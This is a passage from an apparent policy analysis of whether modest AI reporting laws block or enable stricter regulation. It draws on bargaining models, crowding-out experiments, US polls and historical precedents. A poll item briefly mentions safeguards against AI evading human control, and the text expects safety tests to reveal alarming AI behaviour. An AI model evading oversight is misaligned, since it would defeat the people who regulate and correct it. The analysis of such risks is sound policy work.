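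Buisseret and Bernhardt proved that under some conditions an opponent of reform proposes more of it than a reformer does. For this to happen, reformers must be more likely than not to control the agenda after the election, the next pivotal voter must probably want substantial change, and the politicians must care enough about the future. One of their examples is Britain's House of Lords. A Conservative government modernised it slightly in 1958 against Labour opposition, and in 1969 left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish it helped defeat their own government's moderate reform.

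Under the same model, the opposite strategy is better when deadlock is likely. If the next proposer and the next pivotal voter will probably disagree about which way to change the law, today's law is likely to survive, so the reformer should seek the strongest law possible now. This applies to the US Congress, which passes few laws. ARI notes that many state legislatures, including California's, pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, so a reformer there has better reason to expect another chance. But such an active legislature can also revise a modest law more easily.

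Reformers also have to consider that opponents of regulation may win the next election. Suppose the next pivotal voter prefers 20 and an opponent controls the agenda. If the law stands at 60, the voter would rather have no law than keep it, so the opponent can repeal it entirely. If it stands at 30, the voter will accept a cut to 10 but no further. In this model, more regulation can therefore survive a change of government if the existing law is modest than if it is ambitious.

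By this argument, a company that wants to avoid strict rules should support a modest law only if it thinks a stricter one is otherwise likely. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope. That is the reverse of the lock-in claim. The companies may have been wrong, and they also wanted to avoid ordinary compliance costs. But their opposition suggests that they either didn't expect a stronger law soon or thought a modest one would make it more likely.

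Companies can also act before there is any law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves to keep consumers from campaigning for regulation. In their model, this works because campaigning is costly. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a law would be worth 50 to consumers and that winning it would cost them 20. If companies voluntarily provide protections worth slightly more than 30, the law would add less than 20, so consumers would not campaign for it. Companies can then avoid the law while offering less than it would have required.

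Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence for this behaviour in data on toxic chemicals. Companies released less when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. They argue that under some conditions everyone gains from this outcome, because consumers receive most of the protection without paying for the campaign.

That conclusion is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, because the people who decide whether a campaign is worthwhile may underestimate the danger, and a catastrophe would also harm people who had no part in the decision. Voluntary restraint may also end when the threat of regulation does. Brennan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulation was "essential" but within fifteen months was lobbying against a safety provision in SB 1047. A modest law avoids this problem by making companies'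 existing practices compulsory. However, it may also reduce demand for stricter rules, as voluntary programmes did among voters, activists and officials in the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*

### When the world changes and the law does not

The example so far assumes that the first law stays at 30 until someone replaces it. A real law's effects change as technology changes, and AI changes quickly. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2014) call this "drift" and ask why legislators who cannot agree on a new law might still agree to hand authority to an agency.

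In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the legislature needs more than a simple majority to pass a bill, as the US Senate usually does, so a bill must satisfy both a lenient and a strict pivotal legislator. A law that lies between the two legislators' preferences can't be changed, because any change makes one of them worse off. One of their examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, puts the lenient legislator at 0, the strict one at 100 and the existing law at 75. Between the first and second periods, outside events will move the law's effect up or down by 25, with equal probability. If the legislature does nothing, the effect will be 75 in the first period and either 50 or 100 in the second.

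An agency that prefers 75 and can adjust the rules will keep the law's effect at 75 in both periods. Both legislators gain from this because they dislike large swings. They will delegate to any agency that prefers a level between about 69 and 77, even if that preference is slightly wrong from their own point of view. They cannot promise to correct the law themselves, because once its effect has drifted to 50, the lenient legislator likes the result and will block the correction. The legislators' power to block changes also protects the agency, since neither can take away its authority alone.

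This supports Winter and Bullock's advice to let agencies update definitions. But the agency in the example keeps the law close to where it already was, so delegation keeps a modest law from weakening but doesn't make it strong. The example also assumes that drift could go either way, whereas a fixed compute threshold will probably drift only towards covering less. If both legislators know that the effect will fall from 75 to 50, then by the same arithmetic they would still agree to delegate, but only to an agency that prefers a level between about 60 and 64, which is more lenient than the original law.

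Decay also changes the bargaining over a new law. Callander and Martin argue in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* that the usual account of gridlock fails because policies fit the world less well over time. The earlier example suggests one reason. If a first law at 30 becomes so outdated that it works like a law at 10, the pivotal voter who prefers 40 becomes dissatisfied again, and the strict proposer can pass 70 instead of 50. An agency that kept the law working at 30 would have prevented this. Updating a modest law therefore makes it more useful in the meantime but also a greater obstacle to a stronger one later. Someone who fears lock-in might prefer a law that expires on a fixed date. Legislators would then have to negotiate again from a worse fallback, though they might end up with no law.

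### Whether a first law raises or lowers support

All these models except the one about voluntary restraint assume that today's law does not change legislators' underlying preferences. Buisseret and Bernhardt explicitly assume that an election may bring in new people but that today's law does not affect who wins or what the winners want. They acknowledge that real reforms can affect both. The strongest arguments on each side of the lock-in dispute are about these effects, which the worked example represents by d.

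People who fear that a modest first law will reduce public attention to the problem think d is negative. Buisseret and Bernhardt quote TheClean.org, a grassroots coalition for renewable energy that opposed a major US climate bill in 2009. The coalition asked whether the public would see a signing ceremony as a "win" and conclude that the problem was solved, and how anyone could then mobilise people for the steps still needed. The bill passed the House but never became law, so this concern was never tested.

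If the coalition's reasoning applies to AI, a modest first law also reduces support for a stronger one, which adds to the bargaining loss. Suppose that after a first law at 30, the pivotal voter becomes less concerned and prefers a law at 35 instead of 40. The strictest law that can pass then falls from 50 to 40. Each one-point drop in the voter's preference lowers the limit by two points, because the voter both wants a weaker law and is closer to being satisfied with the current one.

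A modest law can also block a stronger one without changing anyone's opinion, by using up the attention of campaigners and legislative committees, who have limited time. But Dickens argues that advocates gave up little by supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither was competing with a stronger bill. A failed attempt at a strong law also uses up attention, and advocates may lose momentum. Before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2024) predicted that a veto would let opponents claim vindication and leave them little reason to work on an alternative.

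The theory of policy feedback predicts a positive d. It holds that laws reshape politics, for example by creating groups that benefit from them and will fight to keep or extend them. Climate policy researchers have turned this into a strategy called sequencing. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) develops a model of it with examples from Germany and California. *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a co-author's summary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, explains that governments should identify the barriers to a stricter policy later and choose today's policy to remove them.

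According to *Step-by-Step* (2024), a later post on the same blog, Legal Planet, climate policy is hardest at the beginning, when it has no strong interest groups behind it but already threatens powerful established industries. Early measures should therefore concentrate on creating new supporters and converting existing groups. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argue that California and the European Union did this by building industries with an interest in cutting emissions and by lowering the cost of the technology. They also warn that the approach can let favoured groups make excessive profits and can create its own lock-in.

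Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, looked for such sequences in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. Earlier support had come mostly from studies of single countries or selected policies. Their finding makes it hard to argue that modest climate measures generally prevent stricter ones, but it doesn't establish that the early measures caused the later ones. Rising public concern could have caused both, a problem Dickens also raises about regulation in general.

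AI reporting laws may build less political support than climate subsidies do. A subsidy for solar power pays manufacturers and installers, who then have jobs and profits to defend. A reporting duty pays almost nobody outside the office that runs it. Compulsory independent audits would work more like the subsidies, because they would create an industry that benefits from more auditing. Those auditors might also resist a licensing system that moved their work to a government agency.

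The information a modest law produces could change support for stronger rules, even if the law creates no new industry. Dickens expects compulsory safety tests and legal protection for whistleblowers to reveal more alarming behaviour by AI systems, which could persuade governments to act. The effect depends on who sees the information. New York's incident reports are closed to public records requests, so they may inform officials without alarming voters. A duty to publish information is more likely to change public opinion, although a long series of reassuring publications could lower support for stronger rules.

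The capacity argument involves another kind of feedback. A legislator who doubts that any government office could run a licensing system competently may change their mind after watching one handle reports well for several years. In the worked example, that change would mean a higher d. If the office handles them badly, the legislator has a new reason to vote against giving it more power.

### When waiting makes sense

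On its own, the bargaining argument counts against every law short of the ideal one. Supporters of a complete halt could use it to oppose licensing, as could supporters of licensing to oppose audits. In a June 2025 commentary, the legal research institute LawAI warned that criticisms of particular AI bills easily become objections that would apply to any law. The lock-in claim avoids this problem only if its supporters can name the stronger law they expect and estimate its chance of passing.

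In the worked example, suppose that someone who wants a strict law will control the agenda later with probability q, and that otherwise nothing more will pass. Without a first law, the result is 80 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of 80q. With a first law at 30, the result is 50 with probability q and 30 otherwise, an average of 30 + 20q. The two averages are equal when q is one half, so the first law lowers the average only if q is above one half. The same threshold holds for any first law weaker than what the pivotal voter prefers, because the strictness lost if the strict proposer gains control equals the strictness gained if nobody does.

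Waiting therefore gives a stricter law on average only if a strong law is more likely than not. That condition is hard to meet, particularly in Congress. The calculation also leaves out the years before the second vote, when the first law would already be in force. Waiting would be even less attractive if the first law raised support, and more attractive if that law lowered support or made a strict proposer less likely to gain control.

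But comparing averages treats every point of strictness as equally valuable, which people who want a halt usually reject. Suppose that only a law at 60 or above would prevent a catastrophe. Without a first law, the chance of passing such a law is q. After a first law at 30, the proposer can reach only 50, so the chance is zero. Waiting is then better, however small q is, unless the first law or some outside event raises the pivotal voter's preference to at least 45. People who agree on every political fact in the example can still disagree about the modest law, depending on whether they think partial measures save lives in proportion to their strictness or save nobody.

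Even if partial measures save nobody on their own, they may affect whether a strict law works. If officials learn to enforce strict laws by first enforcing modest ones, a strict law passed without that experience might not prevent the catastrophe either.

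## Experiments and polls on support for stronger rules

Much of the research on whether modest measures reduce support for strict ones is about the environment. A modest measure has crowded out support for a strict one if participants who have heard about the modest measure are less willing than others to back the strict one.

### Voluntary action by companies

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether companies can avoid strict environmental regulation by voluntarily limiting some of the harm they cause. They ran experiments with voters, government officials and activists, and reached the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company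 in the industry joined.

Full participation is easier to arrange in AI than in most industries because few companies build frontier models. The leaders of the largest US AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). A reporting law achieves full participation automatically because it binds every developer above its threshold.

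But a law differs from a voluntary programme in ways that could raise or lower support for stronger rules. It may reassure people more, because companies cannot leave when it becomes inconvenient. It also involves the government from the start. Some participants may have turned down regulation because they preferred to leave a well-behaved industry alone, which is no longer an option once a reporting law is in place. The experiments are therefore better evidence about company commitments than about reporting laws.

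### A small policy beside a large one

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein came closer to the case of a modest law in six experiments published in Nature Climate Change in 2019, because both of their measures were government policies. The strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The modest one would put households on a renewable energy plan by default, which is a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without restricting them.

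In the early experiments, some participants could adopt only the tax or nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Fewer people in the second group chose the tax, even though they could choose both policies. In later experiments, participants decided on both policies, and the researchers varied the order. Some of these participants considered a different pair of policies: an expansion of the US social security tax and a nudge that enrolled employees in a retirement savings plan. The table gives the share of participants who supported the tax.

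| Experiment, with its total number of participants | Tax offered alone or first | Nudge offered with the tax or before it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and green nudge (201) | 70% | 55% |
| Same policies, tax described as less costly (800) | 72% | 63% |
| Same policies, tax described as more costly (same 800) | 46% | 38% |
| Same policies, costly description (802) | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax and an unrelated retirement nudge (same 802) | 44% | 44% |
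| Carbon tax and green nudge, in sequence (1,208) | 61% | 43% |
| Social security tax and retirement nudge, in sequence (same 1,208) | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax and green nudge, policy school graduates (641) | 76% | 59% |
| Social security tax and retirement nudge, policy school graduates (same 641) | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax and green nudge, no further information (757) | 70% | 60% |

When the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax, support for the tax fell in all nine comparisons, by between 8 and 19 percentage points, though four of the drops were not statistically significant. Support did not fall when the nudge concerned retirement and the tax concerned carbon, which suggests that participants did not simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

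The graduates matter because they resemble the people who write laws. More than half said they had influenced public policy in a current or past position. Crowding out also appeared in a separate analysis of those participants, so professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from it.

In the last experiment, two messages prevented the effect. The researchers told one group, which considered the nudge first, that the nudge would do little overall and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. In this group 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who received no such information. Another group learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% supported the tax. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

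Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein conclude that a nudge gives people false hope that a problem can be solved at little cost. Their participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the first experiment, people rated the nudge and the tax as about equally effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The policy school graduates rated the nudges slightly higher than the taxes.

If AI laws work in the same way, support for a stronger law depends a lot on how sponsors describe the reporting law that comes first. Presenting it as protection against catastrophe may lead legislators to think that the work is finished. Sponsors should lose less support for a later bill if they say that the law lets officials read about a dangerous model but not stop it. But politicians have a reason to call the law protection against catastrophe, since that gives them more credit for passing it.

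These drops in support could occur even if nobody's underlying preferences had changed. The pivotal voter in the bargaining example prefers a strictness of 40. If the strict bill is at 60, this voter accepts it when no law is in force but rejects it after a first law at 30. An experimenter would record a loss of support even though the voter still wanted 40.

Suppose the first law is really at 5, but the voter believes it does as much as a law at 30. The voter rejects the bill at 60 until someone corrects the mistake, and then accepts it. This is the pattern in the last experiment. The experiments may therefore be measuring the bargaining loss, made larger by exaggerated beliefs about the modest policy. Anyone who also treats the measured drop as a fall in the voter's preferred strictness may count the same loss twice.

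### Personal effort and contrary results

Other experiments use people's own efforts as the modest measure. In 2017, Seth Werfel reported survey experiments with more than 14,000 participants in Japan, where many households had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Werfel asked a random group to report what they had done to save energy. These participants were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among those who had done more. Werfel argued that recalling these actions made people feel that enough progress had already been made.

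A New Zealand study, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022), found a similar effect on support for national climate policy in the agricultural sector. The sample was 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties (Landcare Research, *Crowding out*). Some of them first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy but was less likely to lower support for policies to protect biodiversity. As with the retirement nudge, the effect was weaker when the two measures addressed different problems.

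The evidence is mixed. *Moderating spillover* found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support dropped only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals and not on industry. climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*, a summary of Werfel's study, also notes that other researchers have found cases where individual action increased support for government policy.

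The condition about costs gives some reason to expect less crowding out in AI. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol and heating, so voters have a personal motive to believe that a cheaper measure is enough. The direct costs of AI licensing or compulsory audits would fall on a few large companies. But Malhotra and colleagues found crowding out when the regulation would have applied to companies, so it can happen even when a policy spares households.

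Experiments on personal effort also apply less well to AI than experiments on policies do. Few voters have personally done anything about catastrophic risk from AI, so they have little past effort to feel satisfied with. A legislator who voted for a reporting law has done something, and might respond more like Werfel's participants than a voter would.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, draws on this research to advise campaigners, among other things, to present small actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. For an AI law, the equivalent would be to state in its text and publicity which stronger duties should follow. That would also counter later claims that the modest law is a complete solution, but it might lose the votes of legislators who support the law because they hope it will be the last.

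### Choosing between a ban and standards

In one survey on AI, support for a strict measure depended heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters. One question asked them to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When another question offered mandatory safety and security standards as the alternative, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

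The same thing happened with a local ban on data centres. The ban received 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would have to meet safety requirements and other rules. The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the broader ban as mainly a rejection of having no rules.

A voter can prefer a ban to no law, and standards to a ban, without changing their mind. Someone who prefers 40 on the strictness scale would choose a ban at 75 over no law, and standards at 45 over the ban. Many apparent supporters of a ban would choose a weaker law if one were offered, so a poll can show a majority for a ban that would disappear once a bill with strong standards reached the legislature.

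The survey provides less support for the claim that a reporting law blocks standards. The middle option went well beyond reporting, requiring companies to build in safeguards against the use of AI to make biological weapons and against AI evading human control. None of the forced choices offered a reporting duty by itself. Voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They answered after California and New York had passed their laws, and most still wanted more than those laws require.

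To test the lock-in claim directly, researchers could describe California's law to one random group and an unrelated law to another, then ask both groups whether they support licensing or giving officials the power to stop a release. A third group could read about California's law along with a plain statement of what it does not let officials do. If support for licensing were weaker only in the first group, the false hope in the climate experiments would be a good explanation for the AI result as well.

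### Opinion before and after the first state laws

Polls can show whether support for strict rules collapsed after the first state laws of late 2025. Support was high before those laws. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 US adults polled in July and August 2025 favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, while 16% opposed it. In August 2025, the University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, even though respondents took seriously the argument that regulation might harm innovation.

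Support remained high after the laws passed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of US adults supported mandatory publication of safety test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. It also reports that 80% supported a federal power to block an AI system found to pose a risk. In another Verasight survey in September 2026, 63% of respondents said AI should slow down.

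The change from 67% to 63% does not show a decline, because one question asked about a pause with a stated end and the other about slowing down. Such details can greatly affect the results. In a single AI Policy Institute survey, support for the same ban differed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered. Even with identical questions, two surveys with margins of error of about three points could differ by four points by chance.

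Other surveys in 2026 also found widespread concern. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. A September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

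The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better designed to detect change, because it asked its main questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March and of a similar number in June and July. In the first round, nearly two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But both rounds came after the first state laws, so they cannot show whether passing those laws lowered support.

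Gallup (2026) has a question that spans the period, but it measures trust in companies rather than support for regulation. The share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. If the first laws had reassured the public about the industry, trust would more likely have risen. This is weak evidence, however, because the drop is small and many people may never have heard of those laws.

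Even polls that repeated identical questions could not show what the laws caused, because other things changed at the same time. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. If events like this raised support for strict rules by ten points and the state laws lowered it by ten, the polls would show no change even though the lock-in claim was true. Researchers could do somewhat better by comparing changes in support in California with changes in states that passed no such law, but people in those states may also hear about California's law, and Californians may react differently to advances in AI.

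The polls count against the simplest version of the lock-in claim, in which voters hear that a law has passed and stop wanting more. Months after the first laws passed, large majorities still favoured compulsory review and a power to block dangerous systems. The polls cannot rule out that these majorities would have been larger, or felt more strongly, without the laws.

### From voters' support to legislators' time

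A legislature may not act even when support among voters is high. A survey respondent can favour every proposal on a list without giving anything up, but a legislator who spends a month on an AI bill has a month less for everything else. In research on climate policy, Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) distinguish support for a policy from the priority that people give it, because governments have limited budgets, time and capacity.

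A modest law could lower an issue's priority without lowering support for it. For example, a committee might have time for three major bills and rank AI licensing third. If the members decide after passing a reporting law that housing has become more urgent, licensing drops to fourth and gets no hearing, even though a poll would show that they support it as much as before. Most of the evidence from experiments and polls is about support, so it could miss this form of exhausted political will.

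Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach to AI development, but that voters agreed little on who should regulate it. Another Fox News poll found that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023. A competent reporting office might reduce this doubt, as the capacity claim implies, but only if voters learned of its work.

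In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50% of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. A politician could therefore present a modest federal law that blocks stricter state rules as what half the voters asked for, even though the question did not specify how strict the federal law would be.

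Politicians may still find it worthwhile to compete over AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said that concern was bipartisan, that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do, and that either party could gain by convincing voters it had the right approach. Three-quarters of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. If they are right, a legislator who had moved on after a first law would have an electoral reason to return to AI, provided that voters choose candidates partly on that issue. Doing so takes much more commitment than agreeing with a proposal in a survey.

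## How earlier first laws developed

Governments regulated drugs, chemicals, pollution and personal data long before they regulated AI, often starting with a law that required little more than information. Some of those laws led to much stronger ones, while others stood almost unchanged for decades. Six well-documented cases show how a first law can help or hinder the next one. These cases were not randomly sampled, so they cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

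### From drug labels to proof that drugs work

The US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was mainly a labelling law. It made sellers name certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol, opium and cocaine, on a medicine's label, and it banned false labels and adulterated products. It did not require anyone to show that a drug was safe or that it worked.

The government already had scientists who could enforce the act. Harvey Wiley, who led the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, had campaigned for it. According to Junod (2018), *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, Wiley expected chemists to test products for violations and explain any they found to the offenders, who would then comply. The bureau's enforcement staff later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

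New technology and defeats in court soon made the law obsolete, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. In 1911, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where officials could prove the seller meant to deceive.

In 1933 the FDA asked Congress to replace the 1906 act. Walter Campbell, who ran the agency, had enforced the act since 1907, first as chief inspector. According to FDA's *Part II*, the powers the agency wanted included a ban on false claims for drugs, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, and a clear right to inspect factories. Its staff assembled an exhibit of harmful products that they had no power to remove from sale. The capacity claim predicts this kind of behaviour from an office that has spent years enforcing a weak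 law. But the bill was stuck in Congress for five years.

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed 107 people, many of them children. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles, and they recovered most of the stock. They could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. The deaths led Congress to pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June and to include a requirement, missing from the 1933 bill, that companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

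Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, where the company had only given out samples for trials.

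Senator Estes Kefauver was already sponsoring a drug bill that had grown out of an inquiry into prices, but other senators had weakened it badly. Kelsey's story reached the newspapers in July 1962. By October Congress had required companies to prove that new drugs work, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

Drug law is the strongest evidence for the capacity claim. An earlier law had created the office, the reviewer's job and the power to delay a sale, which all helped prevent a disaster. But Congress took 32 years to strengthen the law the first time and 24 the second, and each time it acted only after a drug had killed or disabled children.

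### From ozone research to limits on chemicals

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, agreeing to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and exchange information. The convention set no limits on any chemical. Much of the research and monitoring concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it within about a decade.

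The Vienna Convention's main contribution was a plan for further talks. Negotiators had failed to agree on limits on CFCs, so they asked the United Nations Environment Programme to restart negotiations on a protocol, with 1987 as the target date. The convention came into force only in September 1988, a year after governments had agreed the protocol, so they did not learn to regulate CFCs by running the convention.

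Outside events also helped. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed the protocol before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the loss, but the news made delay harder to defend. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition to international limits. American producers had reason to prefer a treaty over rules that applied only in the United States, because a treaty would also bind their foreign competitors.

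The protocol was also easy to strengthen. Subject to some further conditions, a two-thirds majority of its members can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the decision binds the rest without further ratification. Members used this procedure in the early 1990s to require industrialised countries to end nearly all CFC production by 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment that countries must ratify.

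### Forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which President Ford signed in October 1976, looked much stronger than a reporting law. It authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to gather information about chemicals, require companies to test them, and identify dangerous ones for federal control (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Companies also had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. But the more than 55,000 chemicals already in commerce stayed on sale unless the EPA acted against them.

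EPA found it very hard to act against existing chemicals. Before it could require tests, it had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people were heavily exposed to it, so it often needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would provide it. To restrict a chemical, EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable and choose the least burdensome remedy that would deal with it. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because EPA had not properly considered milder alternatives. After that ruling, EPA banned no other existing chemical under the same power until Congress rewrote the act in 2016.

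Congress knew about the problem for decades. In 1994 GAO, its audit agency, reviewed the act because subcommittee chairs in both chambers were concerned that EPA had been slow to implement it. In 2005 GAO again examined how EPA assessed the risks of existing chemicals. In almost thirty years, EPA had restricted only five of these chemicals or chemical groups.

Until 2016, Congress mostly added narrow provisions. The Congressional Research Service (2015) lists new titles on asbestos in 1986, radon in 1988, lead in 1992, environmental conditions in schools in 2007, and formaldehyde from wood products in 2010. In 2008 Congress also banned certain activities involving mercury. These additions dealt with the chemicals that worried voters most, and may have reduced the pressure to repair the general law. If so, they fit the version of the lock-in claim in which modest measures exhaust the political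 will for stronger ones.

Several pressures, rather than a single disaster, led to the reform of June 2016. States had begun restricting chemicals on their own, the European Union had required companies to supply safety data on chemicals already in use, and shops and consumers had lost confidence in federal oversight. Chemical companies came to want one credible national system. The new law removed the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome remedy, made it easier for EPA to order tests, and set deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals. In return, it limited what states could do about chemicals that EPA was evaluating or had already dealt with.

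The staff and data EPA had built up were useful once the law changed. Congress required the first ten evaluations to come from a priority list the agency had already drawn up. But the office had spent decades building knowledge without a workable power to act on it, so this history partly supports both the capacity claim and the lock-in claim.

### Virginia's privacy law as a template

The chemicals act constrained one legislature for forty years. A first law can also influence legislatures elsewhere, and state privacy law is the best-known recent American example.

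Virginia enacted its Consumer Data Protection Act in March 2021, with the support of Amazon and Microsoft. The act lets residents see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and refuse targeted advertising or the sale of their data. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, so residents cannot sue over violations. A company that corrects a violation within 30 days of a warning avoids a penalty.

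By the end of 2024, nineteen states had broad privacy laws. Apart from California's, nearly all used Virginia's structure and much of its vocabulary. Utah and Iowa gave residents fewer rights than Virginia had. Colorado went further by requiring companies to respect a browser setting that refuses tracking on every site a person visits. Maryland's 2024 law lets companies collect only the data they reasonably need to provide the product a customer requested. But none of these laws gives residents a general right to sue over violations.

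Virginia's example therefore influenced enforcement more than it influenced the list of rights. This is consistent with path dependence, since a legislature can add a right to an existing structure more easily than it can change who enforces the law. But it is also consistent with the simpler explanation that businesses lobby hardest against private lawsuits and might have kept them out of these laws even if Virginia had never acted.

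California's legislature passed a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative. In 2020 voters approved another initiative that strengthened the law, created an agency that could write rules, and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. The modest first law did not prevent a stronger one, partly because Californians can pass laws without the consent of a pivotal legislator.

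Washington State offers weak evidence for the lock-in claim. Virginia borrowed much of its law from a Washington bill that failed repeatedly, largely because legislators disagreed about whether residents should be able to sue. In 2023 Washington passed a narrower law on health data that does let them sue. Legislators in a state that had accepted the Virginia model might have felt less need for such a law. But Washington acted in response to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision ending the constitutional right to abortion, which raised fears about how prosecutors could use health data. Legislators in other states may have been less worried about that.

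### What publishing toxic releases changed

Two US environmental programmes resemble AI reporting laws more closely because they require companies to disclose what they release but do not limit it.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories in certain industries must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and EPA publishes the figures. Only firms with at least ten employees that handle more than a set quantity of a chemical have to report. EPA can add chemicals and industries by rule, and it nearly doubled the list of chemicals in 1994.

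Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Supporters often cite this as proof that publicity alone can change companies' behavior, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reported air emissions with readings from EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the changes in the air. Companies usually estimate their releases, so a new estimation method can lower the reported amount without any real reduction.

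Errors can also exaggerate pollution. A ProPublica reporter investigated a hot spot of cancer-causing air that the inventory showed in Portland, but the pollution turned out not to exist. The data had been public on EPA's website, yet the apparent danger had led to no enforcement or public outcry. An AI office that received an equally alarming but false incident report might also miss the error unless someone visited the company.

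Missing reports seem to have mattered less. An enforcement programme in Minnesota found many companies that had failed to report, but most were small polluters, so the totals barely changed. This is mildly reassuring for AI laws, which concentrate on the largest developers. But a small AI company can sometimes build a dangerous model, while a small factory rarely releases a large share of a state's pollution.

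Even where the reductions were real, other laws may have caused them. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* examined whether disclosure explained the decline in toxic releases at petroleum refineries. Refineries also had to meet limits on ordinary air pollution, and the equipment they installed to meet them could have reduced toxic releases too.

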